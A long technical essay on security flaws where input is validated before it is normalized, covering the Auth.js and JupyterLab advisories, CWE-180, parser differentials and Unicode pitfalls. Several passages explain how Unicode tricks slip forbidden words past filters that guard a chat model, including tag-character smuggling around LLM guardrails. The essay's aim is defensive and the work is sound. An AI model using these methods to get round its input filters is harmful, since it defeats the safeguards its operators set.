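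On 23 July 2026, GitHub published an advisory, reproduced by GCVE, that rated an ordering error in this feature as critical. *CVE-2026-73420* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the error a score of 9.1 out of 10.

| In the proof | In Auth.js |
|---|---|
| *s* | The address as entered |
| F | A check that the address contains a single @ |
| N | Unicode normalization in a later mail library or delivery service |
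| D | Delivery of the sign-in link |

The check was part of a function called the default normalizer. The code comparison *next auth@v4.10.2..next auth@v4.10.3* shows an early version, which converted the address to lower case, removed surrounding spaces and split it at the @ sign. Despite its name, the function did not apply Unicode normalization.

The check counted ordinary @ signs (U+0040) but not the full-width ＠ (U+FF20), a different code point that OSV gives as an example. An address with one of each therefore passed. The application then gave the address to its mail library, which might apply NFKC or NFKD to recipient addresses. If it did, the address would have two ordinary @ signs, and the library could choose a different recipient from the one the application intended.

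An attacker who knew a victim's email address could use this to receive the victim's sign-in link and enter the account without the victim clicking anything.

An application that used Auth.js was vulnerable only if it offered email sign-in, relied on the default normalizer and used a mail sender that normalizes addresses. GitHub's advisory claims that most senders capable of internationalized email do this, but names none and gives no figures. Anymail's *International email (Unicode)*, part of the documentation for a Django mail package, says that mail programs and services convert international domain names in different ways. Developers therefore had to find out what their own sender did. An application could also become vulnerable without any change to its sign-in code if its operator switched to a mail service that normalizes addresses.

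The Auth.js developers corrected the order by applying NFKC normalization before validation, according to NewReleases' copy of the project's release notes, *github nextauthjs/next-auth next-auth@4.24.15*. The full-width @ now becomes an ordinary @ before the check, which finds two @ signs and rejects the address.

The vulnerability is fixed in next-auth 4.24.15 and 5.0.0-beta.32 and in @auth/core 0.41.3. The advisory's version data, OSV's record and GitLab's *GHSA-7rqj-j65f-68wh* (2026) all list 4.24.15 as the first fixed 4.x release, although the advisory's text describes only next-auth versions below 4.24.14 as affected. Anyone using 4.24.14 should therefore upgrade.

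GitHub's advisory also offered two workarounds. Developers could supply a custom function that applies NFKC before any validation and then checks for exactly one @, or they could reject all addresses with non-ASCII characters. The second option is safe whether validation comes before or after normalization, but it excludes people with internationalized addresses.

The function that contained the error started as a security fix. According to GitLab's entry on an earlier flaw, version 4.10.3 (2022) began to normalize the submitted address before the library used it anywhere else. GitLab lists that same version as the first affected by the 2026 flaw. Email sign-in also had a misdelivery problem in October 2025, but GitLab's *GHSA-5jpx-9hw9-2fx4* (2025) attributes that to how the mail library Nodemailer parsed addresses, not to the order of steps.

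### CWE-180, CWE-179 and IDS01-J

GitHub classifies the Auth.js flaw as CWE-180, "Incorrect Behavior Order: Validate Before Canonicalize". The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered list of common software and hardware weaknesses maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organization. Canonicalizing data means converting it into one standard representation, and Unicode normalization is one way to do this.

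In MITRE's example, a program checks whether a file path begins with an approved folder before resolving the path. A path can pass this check and still lead outside the folder by using "..", which refers to the parent folder. The corrected program resolves the path before checking it. MITRE recommends decoding and canonicalizing all input before validation, and warns against decoding it twice because the second decoding can produce dangerous text after the check.

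The broader entry, MITRE's *CWE-179*, covers early validation of any kind, including checks that run before a cleaning step deletes characters. MITRE notes that most reports concern file paths but that the idea applies wherever a program validates input. It also expects these errors to become more frequent as secure programming spreads, because they usually come from badly implemented defences. The history of the Auth.js function fits this expectation well, but one case can't confirm a trend.

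Both entries come from PLOVER, an earlier MITRE collection of vulnerability examples, and have been in the CWE list since its draft of 19 July 2006. They were called "Validate-Before-Canonicalize" and "Early Validation Errors" until MITRE gave them their present titles in April 2008. According to CIRCL, MITRE revised the description of CWE-180 again in CWE 5.0, dated 28 October 2026. CIRCL lists 95 vulnerabilities under that entry.

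The vulnerabilities filed under CWE-180 have less in common than its title suggests. In the industrial software Eclipse BaSyx, an access check evaluated web addresses before the next component removed their trailing slash. Jupyter Enterprise Gateway, a server that starts computing sessions, compared a user number with forbidden values as text, although a later stage ignored spaces around the number. GCVE also lists a faulty path check in the AI agent program OpenClaw. GitHub even files a Fedify flaw under CWE-180 in which the check used the canonical form and the consumer used the raw one. A reviewer who sees CWE-180 in a report therefore still has to work out which stage needs to move.

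*IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them* addresses the Unicode case specifically. It is a rule in the CERT secure coding standard for Java, published by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. MITRE's entry refers to the standard's 2011 edition. The rule's example uses small variants of the angle brackets (U+FE64 and U+FE65), which NFKC converts to < and >. The faulty program searches for angle brackets, finds none and then normalizes the text, which creates an unchecked HTML tag. The correct program performs the same steps but normalizes first.

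MITRE describes IDS01-J as an exact match for CWE-180. This overstates the match, because the rule covers only strings and Unicode normalization, while CWE-180 also covers paths and web addresses. CMU SEI rates the severity of a violation as high and its likelihood as probable. It lists four analysis tools with related checks, yet marks the error as not detectable. That marking is plausible because the error depends on what a later component does, and that component often belongs to another company.

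CMU SEI considers NFKC the most suitable form for validation in many cases. But N in the proof is the normalization the consumer applies, so a developer can't choose a form just because it merges the most characters.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has written a similar guide for Python. Its corrected program applies NFKC and then searches for the regular expression `./` to detect attempts to leave a folder. But a dot in a regular expression matches any character, so the program also flags the harmless path *menu/lunch*. The guide's character table also wrongly lists the slash as U+003F, the question mark, instead of U+002F. Normalizing first ensures that the filter checks the right text, but the developer still has to test the filter's rules.

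### Checks that need the raw text

It is good practice to normalize text before checking what the consumer will do with it. Other checks examine the text as it arrived, and normalizing it first can make them unreliable.

A digital signature lets a recipient verify who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. The sender usually calculates it from the message's exact bytes. If the sender signed *café* with the accent as a separate code point and the recipient applies NFC before verification, the bytes change and verification fails even though the signature is genuine. The application therefore has to verify the signature on the original bytes before it decodes, normalizes and filters the text. If the signature covers a canonical form, as in Fedify, the application should process that form.

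Normalizing text after verifying its signature can still change what the signer wrote, so an application that may have to prove what somebody signed must keep the original text.

Logs used to investigate incidents should also keep the raw text, because NFKC is irreversible. The faulty program in the OpenSSF guide searches the raw text for attacks and normalizes only the copy it prints in its alert. It should search the normalized text and print the raw text, which an investigator would want to read.

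A log entry should contain both the raw and normalized versions of a message and write unusual characters as code points, as in `wa\uFB04e`. This makes ligatures and invisible characters recognizable and keeps a line break in a message from looking like the start of a new entry. Raw messages may contain personal data, so the log needs the same protection as the messages.

Filters also have to detect suspicious characters before normalization. For example, a form can't flag words that mix full-width and ordinary letters after NFKC has converted them all to ordinary ones. An easy test is to compare *s* with N(*s*), much as UserCheck suggests comparing the submitted address with the normalized one to detect aliases.

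A difference between the two versions is weak evidence of the sender's intentions, because Japanese keyboards produce full-width letters, PDF files contain ligatures, and students write superscript exponents. It is therefore a better reason to log a message than to reject it. The comparison also detects only characters that N changes, so Cyrillic lookalikes and zero-width spaces need a separate check.

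An application should limit the length of text both before and after normalization. The later limit is needed because NFKC can lengthen text, and the earlier one keeps overlong text from using computing time. The web framework Django normalized user names before checking their length, so on Windows, where NFKC runs slowly, a very long name could keep the server busy. Vulners scores the flaw 7.5 and lists 3.2.23, 4.1.13 and 4.2.7 as the first unaffected versions.

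## When the filter and the consumer read the same text differently

A filter can check the exact string that the consumer receives and still make the wrong decision, because the two may interpret it by different rules. This disagreement is called a parser differential. A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of its input.

The malformed bytes 63 61 C3 66 65 are a simple example, since a conforming decoder may either drop the stray C3 or replace it. Suppose an application has to keep out the word *cafe*, and the filter and the consumer each decode the bytes for themselves:

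| | Treatment of the stray byte | Text after decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Replaces it | ca�fe |
| Consumer | Drops it | cafe |

The filter finds no *cafe* and accepts the message, and the consumer then acts on the forbidden word. Both decoders follow the standard, and the filter correctly decodes before it checks. Applying NFKC in both places would not fix the mismatch, because NFKC leaves U+FFFD unchanged.

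A developer can fix an order error by moving the check, because the filter would have produced the correct result on a later version of the text. To fix a parser differential, the developer has to change the filter's rules or the consumer's until both parse the text the same way, since moving the check doesn't help.

### Early cases

*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, a classification of input-handling errors by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, credits the concept to Dan Kaminsky, Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson. In 2009, those three demonstrated more than 20 differences in how software libraries read the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites.

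*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes one such difference, in which certificate authorities allowed a null character (U+0000) inside a website's name, while some browsers treated it as the end of the name. An applicant could therefore request a certificate for a name consisting of someone else's domain, a null and the applicant's own domain. The authority checked the whole name and signed the certificate, but these browsers read only the part before the null and accepted the applicant's site as the other domain's.

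The database PostgreSQL had a similar problem with text encodings in 2006. In ASCII the byte 5C is a backslash, but in Shift-JIS, an older encoding for Japanese, it can also be the second byte of a character, as in 表 (95 5C). A program that assumes one byte per character reads the 5C as a backslash, while a database set to Shift-JIS reads the two bytes together as 表. Programs often put a backslash before a quotation mark to show that the mark is part of the text, so the two readings could put the end of a string in different places. Sassaman and colleagues describe two flaws in PostgreSQL through which a program that checked strings without accounting for the encoding could accept one that the database then ended too early.

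Momot and colleagues give the Android Master Key flaws as another example. Android used one parser to verify an app's signature and another to install the app. The two parsers interpreted the same package file differently, so an attacker could get a phone to install unverified contents. The fix eventually included using one parser for both jobs.

### Should a program repair malformed input?

Patterson, Sassaman and Bratus helped found language-theoretic security, or LangSec. It treats a program's acceptable input as a formal language, a precisely defined set of strings that a grammar usually describes. A program should check that its input belongs to this set, and reject it if it doesn't, before doing any further work. If several programs handle the same message, their security depends on all of them interpreting it the same way.

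LangSec's proponents therefore object to programs that silently repair bad input. Each repair follows a rule that appears in no specification, and another programmer will probably choose a different one. Momot and colleagues want a program to reject a message that contains illegal elements instead of dropping those elements and continuing. They blame the "correcting" parsers of PDF and Flash for making these formats popular with attackers, since someone writing a separate checker can't know which defects the reading program will fix.

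They also surveyed 47 vulnerabilities reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. By their estimate, better input handling would have prevented 35 of them, a striking share for a cryptography library. Of those 35, 11 came mainly from processing invalid input or failing to reject it. These figures are suggestive at best, because the researchers sorted the cases into their own categories and studied only one library.

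The opposing tradition goes back to Jon Postel, who wrote in internet specifications from 1980 that programs should be strict in what they send and liberal in what they accept. According to Allman (2011), in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, the purpose was to let different implementations of network services work together as well as possible. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in the Internet Architecture Board document *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, grant that this made sense, because specifications always have gaps and engineers learn more from a flawed protocol in use than from a perfect one on paper. Flexibility also helps when ordinary people write the input, as with web pages. And some deployed software can't be updated, so programs that communicate with it have little choice but to tolerate its errors.

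But Thomson and Schinazi find that tolerating errors does more harm over time. Once most programs accept a certain error, new programs must accept it too, and it becomes an unwritten part of the protocol. Their best example of fixing this is BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes. Its specification required a router to restart the connection after an invalid update, but few implementations did so, and many treated the affected route as withdrawn instead. A later standard adopted this practice and specified the required action for each kind of error. BGP still tolerates errors, but routers that follow the new standard now do so in the same way.

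*A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) is closer to this position than its slogan, "Be definite about what you accept", suggests. It credits the principle with much of the internet's success and approves of tolerance where it can't affect how anything else is interpreted. For example, a program can log an unknown error code in a fixed-length field and read on. A comparable case in text is an emoji newer than the server's software, which is well-formed UTF-8 and doesn't change how the characters around it are decoded.

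People disagree about how much Postel wanted programs to tolerate. In *OT*, a mailing-list post marked as off topic, Levine (2024) reports that, according to people who knew Postel, he meant tolerance for ambiguous specifications, not for plainly wrong input. This is hearsay, but it fits Postel's 1980 wording, which mentions "the possibility of differing interpretations". Even this narrower tolerance doesn't prevent parser differentials, because two programmers can each resolve an ambiguity generously but in different ways.

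Rejecting a whole question because of one stray byte from an old document would be a strange policy for a chat application. The application can repair the text instead, provided one component does the repair and both the filter and the consumer receive the result as a string. If both receive *ca�fe*, the disagreement in the first example disappears.

### The condition on classes of strings

The consumer C sorts all possible strings into classes. Two strings *s* and *t* are in the same class if the consumer treats them alike, that is, if C(*s*) = C(*t*). For a file system that ignores case, *menu*, *Menu* and *MENU* form one class. If the application must not open this file, all three names are forbidden, since they lead to the same result. The filter F has to meet the following condition:

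If C(*s*) = C(*t*) and C(*t*) is forbidden, then F(*s*) = reject.

In words, if one member of a class is forbidden, the filter must reject every member.

An order error is one way of breaking this condition. If the consumer normalizes its input, so that C(*s*) = D(N(*s*)), then *s* and N(*s*) are always in the same class, because N is idempotent:

C(N(*s*)) = D(N(N(*s*))) = D(N(*s*)) = C(*s*)

The bakery's filter rejected *waffle* in plain letters but accepted it spelled with the ligature, although the ordering software treats both as the same forbidden word. Normalizing before filtering makes the two spellings identical. But if the ordering software also ignores case, the filter should reject *Waffle* too, and a case-sensitive filter will accept it no matter how early the pipeline normalizes the text.

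A filter with a word list can't store every member of every class. It usually computes a comparison key K(*s*), such as the lower-case NFKC version of the string, and looks for that key among the keys of the listed entries. Suppose a blocklist names at least one member of each forbidden class. The filter then meets the condition whenever

C(*s*) = C(*t*) implies K(*s*) = K(*t*).

The key must merge all strings that the consumer merges, and it may merge more. For an allowlist the implication has to run the other way:

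K(*s*) = K(*t*) implies C(*s*) = C(*t*).

Here the key must not merge strings that the consumer distinguishes, as NFKC merged *menu.txt* with its full-width spelling. Developers like to reuse one comparison function for both lists, which is safe in general only if the function distinguishes exactly the same strings as the consumer.

### Missed cases and needless rejections

A filter can mistakenly accept a forbidden string, which breaks the condition, or reject a permitted one, which the condition allows but the user won't like. Sassaman and colleagues define properties that rule out each mistake in parsers. A sound parser accepts only strings in its language, and a complete parser accepts all of them.

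Suppose a file system ignores case but treats hyphens as significant, and the application must not open *menu.txt*. Three possible keys give these results:

| Comparison key | *MENU.txt* (forbidden) | *me-nu.txt* (permitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | Accepted: a missed case | Accepted |
| Lower case | Rejected | Accepted |
| Lower case without hyphens | Rejected | Rejected needlessly |

A reviewer should count missed forbidden requests and needless rejections separately. If 10 of 10,000 requests are forbidden, and a filter misses 5 of them and needlessly rejects 5 others, it has decided 99.9% of the requests correctly but let through half of the forbidden ones.

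Ordinary traffic gives a fair picture of how often the filter rejects text needlessly, because ordinary users encounter those rejections. It can badly understate missed cases, because someone trying to get past the filter needs to find only one accepted string from a forbidden class and can then send it as often as they like.

### JupyterLab's extension blocklist

In the JupyterLab flaw of July 2026 (CVE-2026-73416), the filter normalized first but still broke the condition. Operators of shared JupyterLab installations can block certain extensions (add-on packages). When a user requests an extension, JupyterLab compares its name with the operator's blocklist and, if it finds no match, passes the name to pip, Python's standard package installer. Pip fetches the package from the Python Package Index (PyPI).

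Package names on PyPI have several equivalent spellings. Corgea (2026), a security vendor, explains in its account of the flaw that pip ignores case and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as the same. Pip would therefore download an imaginary package called *menu-tools* if a user asked for *menu_tools* or *Menu.Tools*.

| In the condition | In JupyterLab |
|---|---|
| *s* | The package name that the user requests |
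| K | JupyterLab's own simplification of names |
| F | The comparison with the operator's blocklist |
| C | The package that pip installs |

JupyterLab simplified both the requested package name and the names on its blocklist before comparing them. But this simplification was weaker than PyPI's, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-73416 Detail*, the record in the US government's vulnerability database. JupyterLab treated some spellings as different names when pip treated them as the same one. A user could therefore request a blocked package under a spelling that didn't match the list and still receive it.

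According to Corgea, the developers fixed the flaw by replacing their own function with `canonicalize_name` from Python's `packaging` library and applying it to both sides of the comparison. K now agrees with pip's rule, but the order of the steps is unchanged. Even so, Corgea describes the flaw as a check on names that the installer canonicalizes only later, and GitHub files it under CWE-180. That is defensible, because JupyterLab did check the name before pip converted it. But a developer who took the CWE title as an instruction might have moved the weak function earlier, where it would have failed in the same way.

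The flaw's practical effect was limited. OSV's *CVE-2026-73416* (2026) scores it 6.1 out of 10. According to the advisory that GCVE reproduces, the flaw mattered only if the operator relied on a list to restrict installations, the default extension manager was active, and users had no other way to run code on the server. Users who could already run code could install packages directly. Where all three conditions held, a user could install an extension that runs arbitrary code and evade limits on uploads or downloads, but gained no access to new data. Versions 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 contain the fix.

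An allowlist with the same kind of weakness would only have annoyed users. If the key merges fewer names than pip does, an unusual spelling of an approved package doesn't match its entry, and the filter needlessly rejects it.

*@fastify/static*, which serves files for the web framework Fastify, had an ordinary ordering error at almost the same time (CVE-2026-7120). Developers can give the package a function that decides which paths a visitor may open. According to GCVE, the package called this function before it removed doubled slashes and resolved the dots that stand for the current or parent folder. A path could therefore differ from a forbidden one during the check but still lead to the same file. The package already converted paths correctly, so the check only had to use the result, whereas JupyterLab had to adopt a different conversion. Version 10.1.2 fixes the flaw.

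### When a filter can match the consumer exactly

A developer can meet the condition exactly if the consumer's rules are published and always give the same result for the same input. PyPI's rule for package names, for example, is short, and a library function implements it.

For more complicated input, the surest method is to use the consumer's own parser in the filter. Sassaman and colleagues describe Dejector, a tool from 2005 that checks database queries against a set of approved query structures. Dejector took its grammar directly from PostgreSQL, while similar tools used a general SQL grammar, which may differ from what a particular database accepts. This tied Dejector to one revision of PostgreSQL's parser, so an operator who updated the database had to update the filter too.

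If two parsers remain separate, somebody has to verify that they agree. An algorithm can do this for only some kinds of language. A program can compare any two basic regular expressions and find a string on which they differ, if there is one. The problem is also solvable for deterministic context-free languages, which include many nested formats, although Momot and colleagues consider the method hardly practical for software developers. No algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of context-free grammars.

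Sassaman and colleagues conclude from this that it is a mistake to protect a weak program with a monitor that imitates its behaviour, because for complex formats the monitor replaces one unsolvable problem with another. This is a serious objection to many filters, but the mathematical result only rules out a procedure that works for every pair of grammars. A particular pair may still be easy to compare. The result also concerns exact agreement, so a filter that rejects more than necessary, such as a rule that accepts only ASCII addresses, can be sound without imitating the consumer perfectly.

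A developer who doesn't know the consumer's rules has to approximate them, as with the mail services behind the Auth.js flaw or a hosted model's tokenizer. The developer can test how the consumer treats a sample of strings, but the sample may omit a string that the filter and the consumer read differently. An update can also change the consumer's rules after the test.

With a language model, the set of spellings equivalent to a word has no clear boundary, because the model may interpret a spelling as that word even when no published rule connects the two. It will probably interpret *wafle* as *waffle*, and perhaps *wafl* too, but is unlikely to interpret *wl* that way. The developer has to choose which spellings to block, and blocking more of them reduces missed cases but increases needless rejections.

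Sometimes a second check can avoid this difficulty. If an assistant must not open *menu.txt*, the application can check the file name the model passes to the file system, after the model has interpreted the user's message. The consumer at that point is the file system, whose rules the developer can look up. If the model must not discuss a subject, there is no such point, and the filter has to work with an approximation.

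## How later steps can bring forbidden text back

A filter's result applies only to the string it checked. If a later stage changes that string, the pipeline stays safe as long as the stage never turns permitted text into forbidden text. Normalization can turn permitted text into a blocked word, but it is idempotent, so the filter can normalize the text before checking it, and normalizing it again later will not change it. Other stages delete characters, replace them with different ones or join the text to other text, and some of these are not idempotent.

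A filter's rule matters as much as the stage at which it runs. The table below compares two rules for the bakery's ordering assistant. One rejects any message that contains *waffle*, and the other accepts only messages made up of ASCII letters and spaces.

| Later step | No *waffle* in the text | Only ASCII letters and spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off the end | Still holds | Still holds |
| Deleting characters | Can fail | Still holds |
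| Mapping characters to others | Can fail | Holds if the mapping yields only ASCII letters and spaces |
| Joining two accepted texts | Can fail | Still holds |

The ASCII rule checks each character separately, so its result doesn't depend on which characters are adjacent. A blocked word is a specific sequence of characters, and deletion and joining can both create that sequence by making different characters adjacent.

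### Deleting characters behind the filter

Web pages often contain soft hyphens (U+00AD), which mark where a browser may break a long word and are invisible unless it breaks there. If a customer copies *waffle* from such a page with a soft hyphen between the two f's, a filter that blocks *waffle* won't match it and will accept the message. If a later stage deletes invisible characters, the model receives the blocked word.

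The best-known warning about this is in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* (Unicode Technical Report #36). In its example, a gateway looks for the word "delete" and receives "deXlete", where X is a noncharacter, a code point that Unicode reserves for programs' internal use. The gateway lets the text through. An internal process then silently removes the X, and "delete" appears at a point where nothing checks for it. Some versions of the Unicode Standard before 5.2 allowed programs to delete noncharacters and still claim to have preserved the text. The Consortium has not maintained the report since 2014 and cautions that some of its recommendations may now mislead, but the argument about deletion doesn't depend on a Unicode version.

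Encoding converters can also delete parts of their input. Some older East Asian encodings use control sequences to switch between character sets. If a sender switches to another set and immediately back in the middle of a word, the two switches encode no text, and a converter may drop them. A security program that expects at least one character between the switches may not recognise the word. According to the Consortium, a converter should either stop with an error or replace such an empty switch with something visible.

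Deleting a fixed set of code points is normally idempotent, so the developer can move this step in front of the filter, as with normalization. Deleting whole words in a single pass is not idempotent, since removing *waffle* from *wafwafflefle* leaves *waffle*.

The order of deletion and normalization also matters. A zero-width non-joiner between the e and its accent in *café* prevents NFC from combining them. If the pipeline normalizes first and then deletes the non-joiner, the result is the five-code-point spelling, which doesn't match a blocklist in NFC. Deleting first solves this case. But if the deletion list contains the Hangul filler U+1160 and not its compatibility variant U+3164, the variant survives deletion, and NFKC then converts it to U+1160. The list should therefore contain every character that normalization can convert into one of its entries.

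### How two leftover surrogates form a new character

*Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a post on the AWS security blog, describes a less obvious case involving tag characters, which can carry text that a person doesn't see but a model may read. The post examines a Java function, often recommended online, that goes through the text once and copies every code point except the tag characters.

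Java stores a tag character as a surrogate pair, a high surrogate followed by a low one. Suppose the text contains two high surrogates followed by two low ones, chosen so that a high and a low one together encode a tag character. The function proceeds as follows:

1. The first high surrogate has another high surrogate after it, so it belongs to no pair. The function sees an unpaired surrogate, which is outside the tag range, and copies it.
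2. The second high surrogate and the first low one form a tag character. The function leaves it out.
3. The last low surrogate has no partner left, and the function copies it.

The deletion leaves the two copied surrogates adjacent in the output, where they form a tag character. This can happen because the function checks code points but builds its result from 16-bit units. The function also has a simpler fault that AWS doesn't mention. Its comparisons leave both endpoints out of the tag range, so it keeps U+E007F, the character that ends a flag sequence.

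AWS's repair repeats the deletion until a pass changes nothing. Every pass that changes the text makes it shorter, so a text of *n* units needs at most *n* + 1 passes, including the last one, which changes nothing.

Repeated passes can be slow if they delete only tag characters. With 10,000 high surrogates followed by 10,000 low ones, each pass removes only the middle pair, so the function needs 10,000 passes and reads about 100 million units in total. AWS's version avoids this by also removing unpaired surrogates. After its first pass, every remaining surrogate belongs to a complete pair that encodes some other character, so no new tag character can form and the second pass removes nothing. The loop is harmless, but the repair works because the function removes unpaired surrogates.

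However, the published Java code also deletes some valid characters. It checks for surrogates after converting each code point to a 16-bit value, which keeps only the last four hexadecimal digits. U+1D800, a hand shape in a script for writing sign languages, becomes D800, a surrogate value, so the function drops it. It also drops every other code point above U+FFFF whose last four digits lie between D800 and DFFF, including 2,048 rare Chinese characters from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF. Common emoji lie outside these ranges, so the function keeps them.

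The fix is to compare the whole code point with the surrogate range. AWS's Python version does this, and it needs no loop because Python strings consist of code points and adjacent surrogates don't merge. The two samples therefore return different results for the same sign-language text. A company that runs the Java version in its filter service and the Python version in front of the model would create a parser differential.

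Deleting tag characters also has a cost that AWS acknowledges. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales turn into plain black flags.

### Rejecting or replacing instead

Removing an unpaired surrogate joins the text on either side of it, which can form a forbidden word. If one stands between *waf* and *fle*, AWS's function produces *waffle*, so a word filter has to run after that function. The Unicode Consortium strongly discourages deleting unpaired surrogates for this reason.

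An application can reject malformed text altogether, which leaves no output that could contain anything forbidden. But the malformed text may not be the sender's fault. For example, a Java program that shortens a message to a fixed number of 16-bit units can cut an emoji in half and leave an unpaired surrogate at the end.

A gentler method replaces each malformed piece with the replacement character U+FFFD. This cannot bring back a blocked word that consists of ordinary letters, because it adds no letters and leaves a U+FFFD wherever a malformed piece separated two of them. If *waffle* appears after the replacement, it was already in the earlier text, where the filter would have found it. The Unicode Consortium recommends U+FFFD because it has no function in programming languages or data formats. Where the output encoding lacks it, a question mark is a common substitute. A full stop would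 be a poor choice in a file name, where it can have a function.

The replacement must not remove valid characters either. In UTF-8, the byte E3 begins a three-byte character. In the sequence E3 80 22, however, 22 cannot be the third byte of that character because it is a complete character, the quotation mark. Some converters treat all three bytes as one error and remove the quotation mark, which can change where quoted text ends in a web page. A careful converter replaces only E3 80 and continues with the quotation mark.

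The browser developer Sivonen, in *Request to Retract Consensus 151-C19 and Action Item 151-A134*, likewise calls it dangerous to drop malformed sequences silently and considers it uncontroversial that each should yield at least one replacement character. Unicode 9.0 let a converter treat a sequence of several bad bytes as one error or as several, so two correct converters could insert different numbers of replacement characters and return texts of different lengths. This doesn't affect a search for a word, but it can affect a rule such as "inspect the first 500 characters".

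AWS offers blocking as an alternative to its cleaning function. Its guardrail service lets a developer define a forbidden topic with a description and sample phrases, and AWS suggests two such topics for tag characters. However, all five sample phrases for surrogate pairs encode code points that are 256 too high. The pair DB40 DD41, for instance, encodes U+E0141, a variation selector, which specifies a particular glyph for the character before it. The tag counterpart of the letter A is DB40 DC41. A developer would need to correct the samples before using the configuration, and AWS advises testing it with ordinary traffic.

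### Mapping lookalike characters

A mapping step replaces characters according to a table. If a filter blocks *cafe* but accepts it spelled with a Cyrillic а, a later mapping step that replaces Cyrillic lookalikes with Latin letters produces the blocked word.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), or UTS #39, includes a table of lookalike characters. The table assigns each listed character a prototype, a sequence of one or more characters that represents its shape. For example, the prototype of œ is the letters o and e. A character that isn't listed is its own prototype. UTS #39 uses the table to compute a skeleton of each string, and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical.

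For text that runs only from left to right, the algorithm has four steps in a fixed order. Here they process *café* with a Cyrillic а and a soft hyphen:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Input | c, Cyrillic а, soft hyphen, f, é |
| 1. Convert to NFD | c, Cyrillic а, soft hyphen, f, e, acute accent |
| 2. Delete the characters that Unicode classes as ignorable by default | c, Cyrillic а, f, e, acute accent |
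| 3. Replace each character with its prototype | c, Latin a, f, e, acute accent |
| 4. Convert to NFD again | No change here |

The fourth step is necessary because the second and third can leave combining marks in the wrong order, for example by deleting an invisible character between two marks.

A computer stores text with Hebrew or Arabic letters in reading order, and the bidirectional algorithm works out the order on the screen, where those letters run from right to left. Two strings stored in different orders can therefore look the same. Under UTS #39, a program first puts the characters of such text into display order, moves combining marks back behind their letters, and mirrors brackets and similar signs where the display would. It then carries out the four steps. The Unicode Consortium states that doing the four steps before the reordering and mirroring can change the result, so a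 program must keep this order.

UTS #39 has an example that shows why. Without its vowel points and dots, it compares these two strings, listed in stored order:

- Latin A, 1, <, Hebrew shin
- Greek Α, Hebrew shin, >, 1

In a left-to-right paragraph, a digit after a Hebrew letter joins the right-to-left run. The second string therefore looks like the first: Α, 1, <, shin, with its > mirrored to <. The table maps the Greek Α to the Latin A and the digit 1 to the letter l, so both skeletons are A, l, <, shin.

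If a program applies the table before reordering, the digit at the end of the second string becomes a Latin l, which is a left-to-right letter and doesn't join the Hebrew run. The reordering then changes nothing, and the result is A, shin, >, l. The first string still gives A, l, <, shin, so the program reports that the two strings are not confusable even though they look the same.

A skeleton is a comparison key, like K in the discussion of file names, and a filter must compute it for both the blocklist and the message. It isn't meant to replace the message. If an application passed the skeleton to the model, a question about table 11 would become a question about table ll. UTS #39 says not to use the mappings to normalize identifiers. Skeletons can also change between Unicode versions, so an operator who updates the data must recompute any stored skeletons, and two services can compare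 skeletons only if both use the same version.

Encoding conversion can also produce characters that no filter has seen. Python can store a byte it cannot decode as an unpaired surrogate (the byte 0x81 becomes U+DC81) and restore the byte later if the program uses the same encoding in both directions. If a different converter converts the text back, it may turn the surrogate into an ordinary character, such as a slash. The Unicode Consortium has a cardinal rule that a transformation must not create a character where no valid one existed. It considers Python's method unlikely to cause trouble in its intended use, which is file names on a single system. There the method applies only to bytes 0x80 and above in ASCII-based encodings, so it cannot produce an ASCII character.

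### Thirty-one characters with two meanings

The lookalike table and NFKC sometimes replace the same character differently. The programmer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, lists the cases for Latin letters and digits in Unicode 16.0:

| Characters | Lookalike table | NFKC | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s (ſ) | f | s | 1 |
| Styled forms of capital I | l | I | 16 |
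| Styled forms of the digit 0 | O | 0 | 7 |
| Styled forms of the digit 1 | l | 1 | 7 |

Both standards are correct. The table records what a character looks like, and the long s in old books looks like an f. NFKC instead converts the character to the letter it represents, which is s.

Whether the disagreement affects a pipeline depends on the pipeline's steps and their order. Suppose the bakery has run out of sourdough and blocks *sour*. One customer writes *ſour*, using the old long s, and another orders *𝐈ce* cream, using a bold mathematical I.

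| Order of steps | *ſour* | *𝐈ce* |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC, then table | sour | lce |
| Table, then NFKC | four | lce |
| NFKC, then lower case, then table | sour | ice |

With the table first, the filter lets *ſour* through. If the bakery had blocked *four* instead, the filter would needlessly reject the message.

The number 31 overstates the problem, as the second column shows. With the full table and no other step, only the long s gives a different result depending on the order. The other 30 characters give the same result either way because the table also has entries for plain I, 0 and 1. For example, a styled I that NFKC has turned into a plain I still ends up as l. The order can matter for these characters when another step intervenes. Lower-casing, for instance, turns I into i, which the table leaves alone. A shortened table without entries for plain I, 0 and 1 has a similar effect.

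paultendo recommends such a shortened table for user names. His program applies NFKC, then rejects any name that still contains a lookalike of a Latin letter. Since NFKC has already dealt with most styled characters, about 613 of some 6,565 entries are enough. This is sensible for user names in Latin letters, but a chat filter built this way would reject every message in Russian, because the ordinary Cyrillic а is on the list. A chat filter needs a narrower test, such as comparing the skeleton of each word with the skeletons of the blocked words.

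According to paultendo, UTS #39 doesn't explain how to combine its table with NFKC. The Unicode 18.0 edition does state that the volunteers who collected the data did not focus primarily on characters that NFKC would change, so a program shouldn't rely on the table alone for full-width or mathematical letters. The right order depends on how the component that receives the text processes it. If the tokenizer applies NFKC, the model receives *sour*, so the filter should apply NFKC before it computes the skeleton.

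### Case folding in NFKC_Casefold and PRECIS

Most text pipelines convert text to lower case, and this step has to come after NFKC. Unicode's mathematical letters have no lower-case mappings, so lower-casing leaves the bold letter in *𝐖affle* unchanged. If NFKC runs afterward, it produces *Waffle* with a capital, and a case-sensitive search for *waffle* misses it, whereas running NFKC first produces *waffle*.

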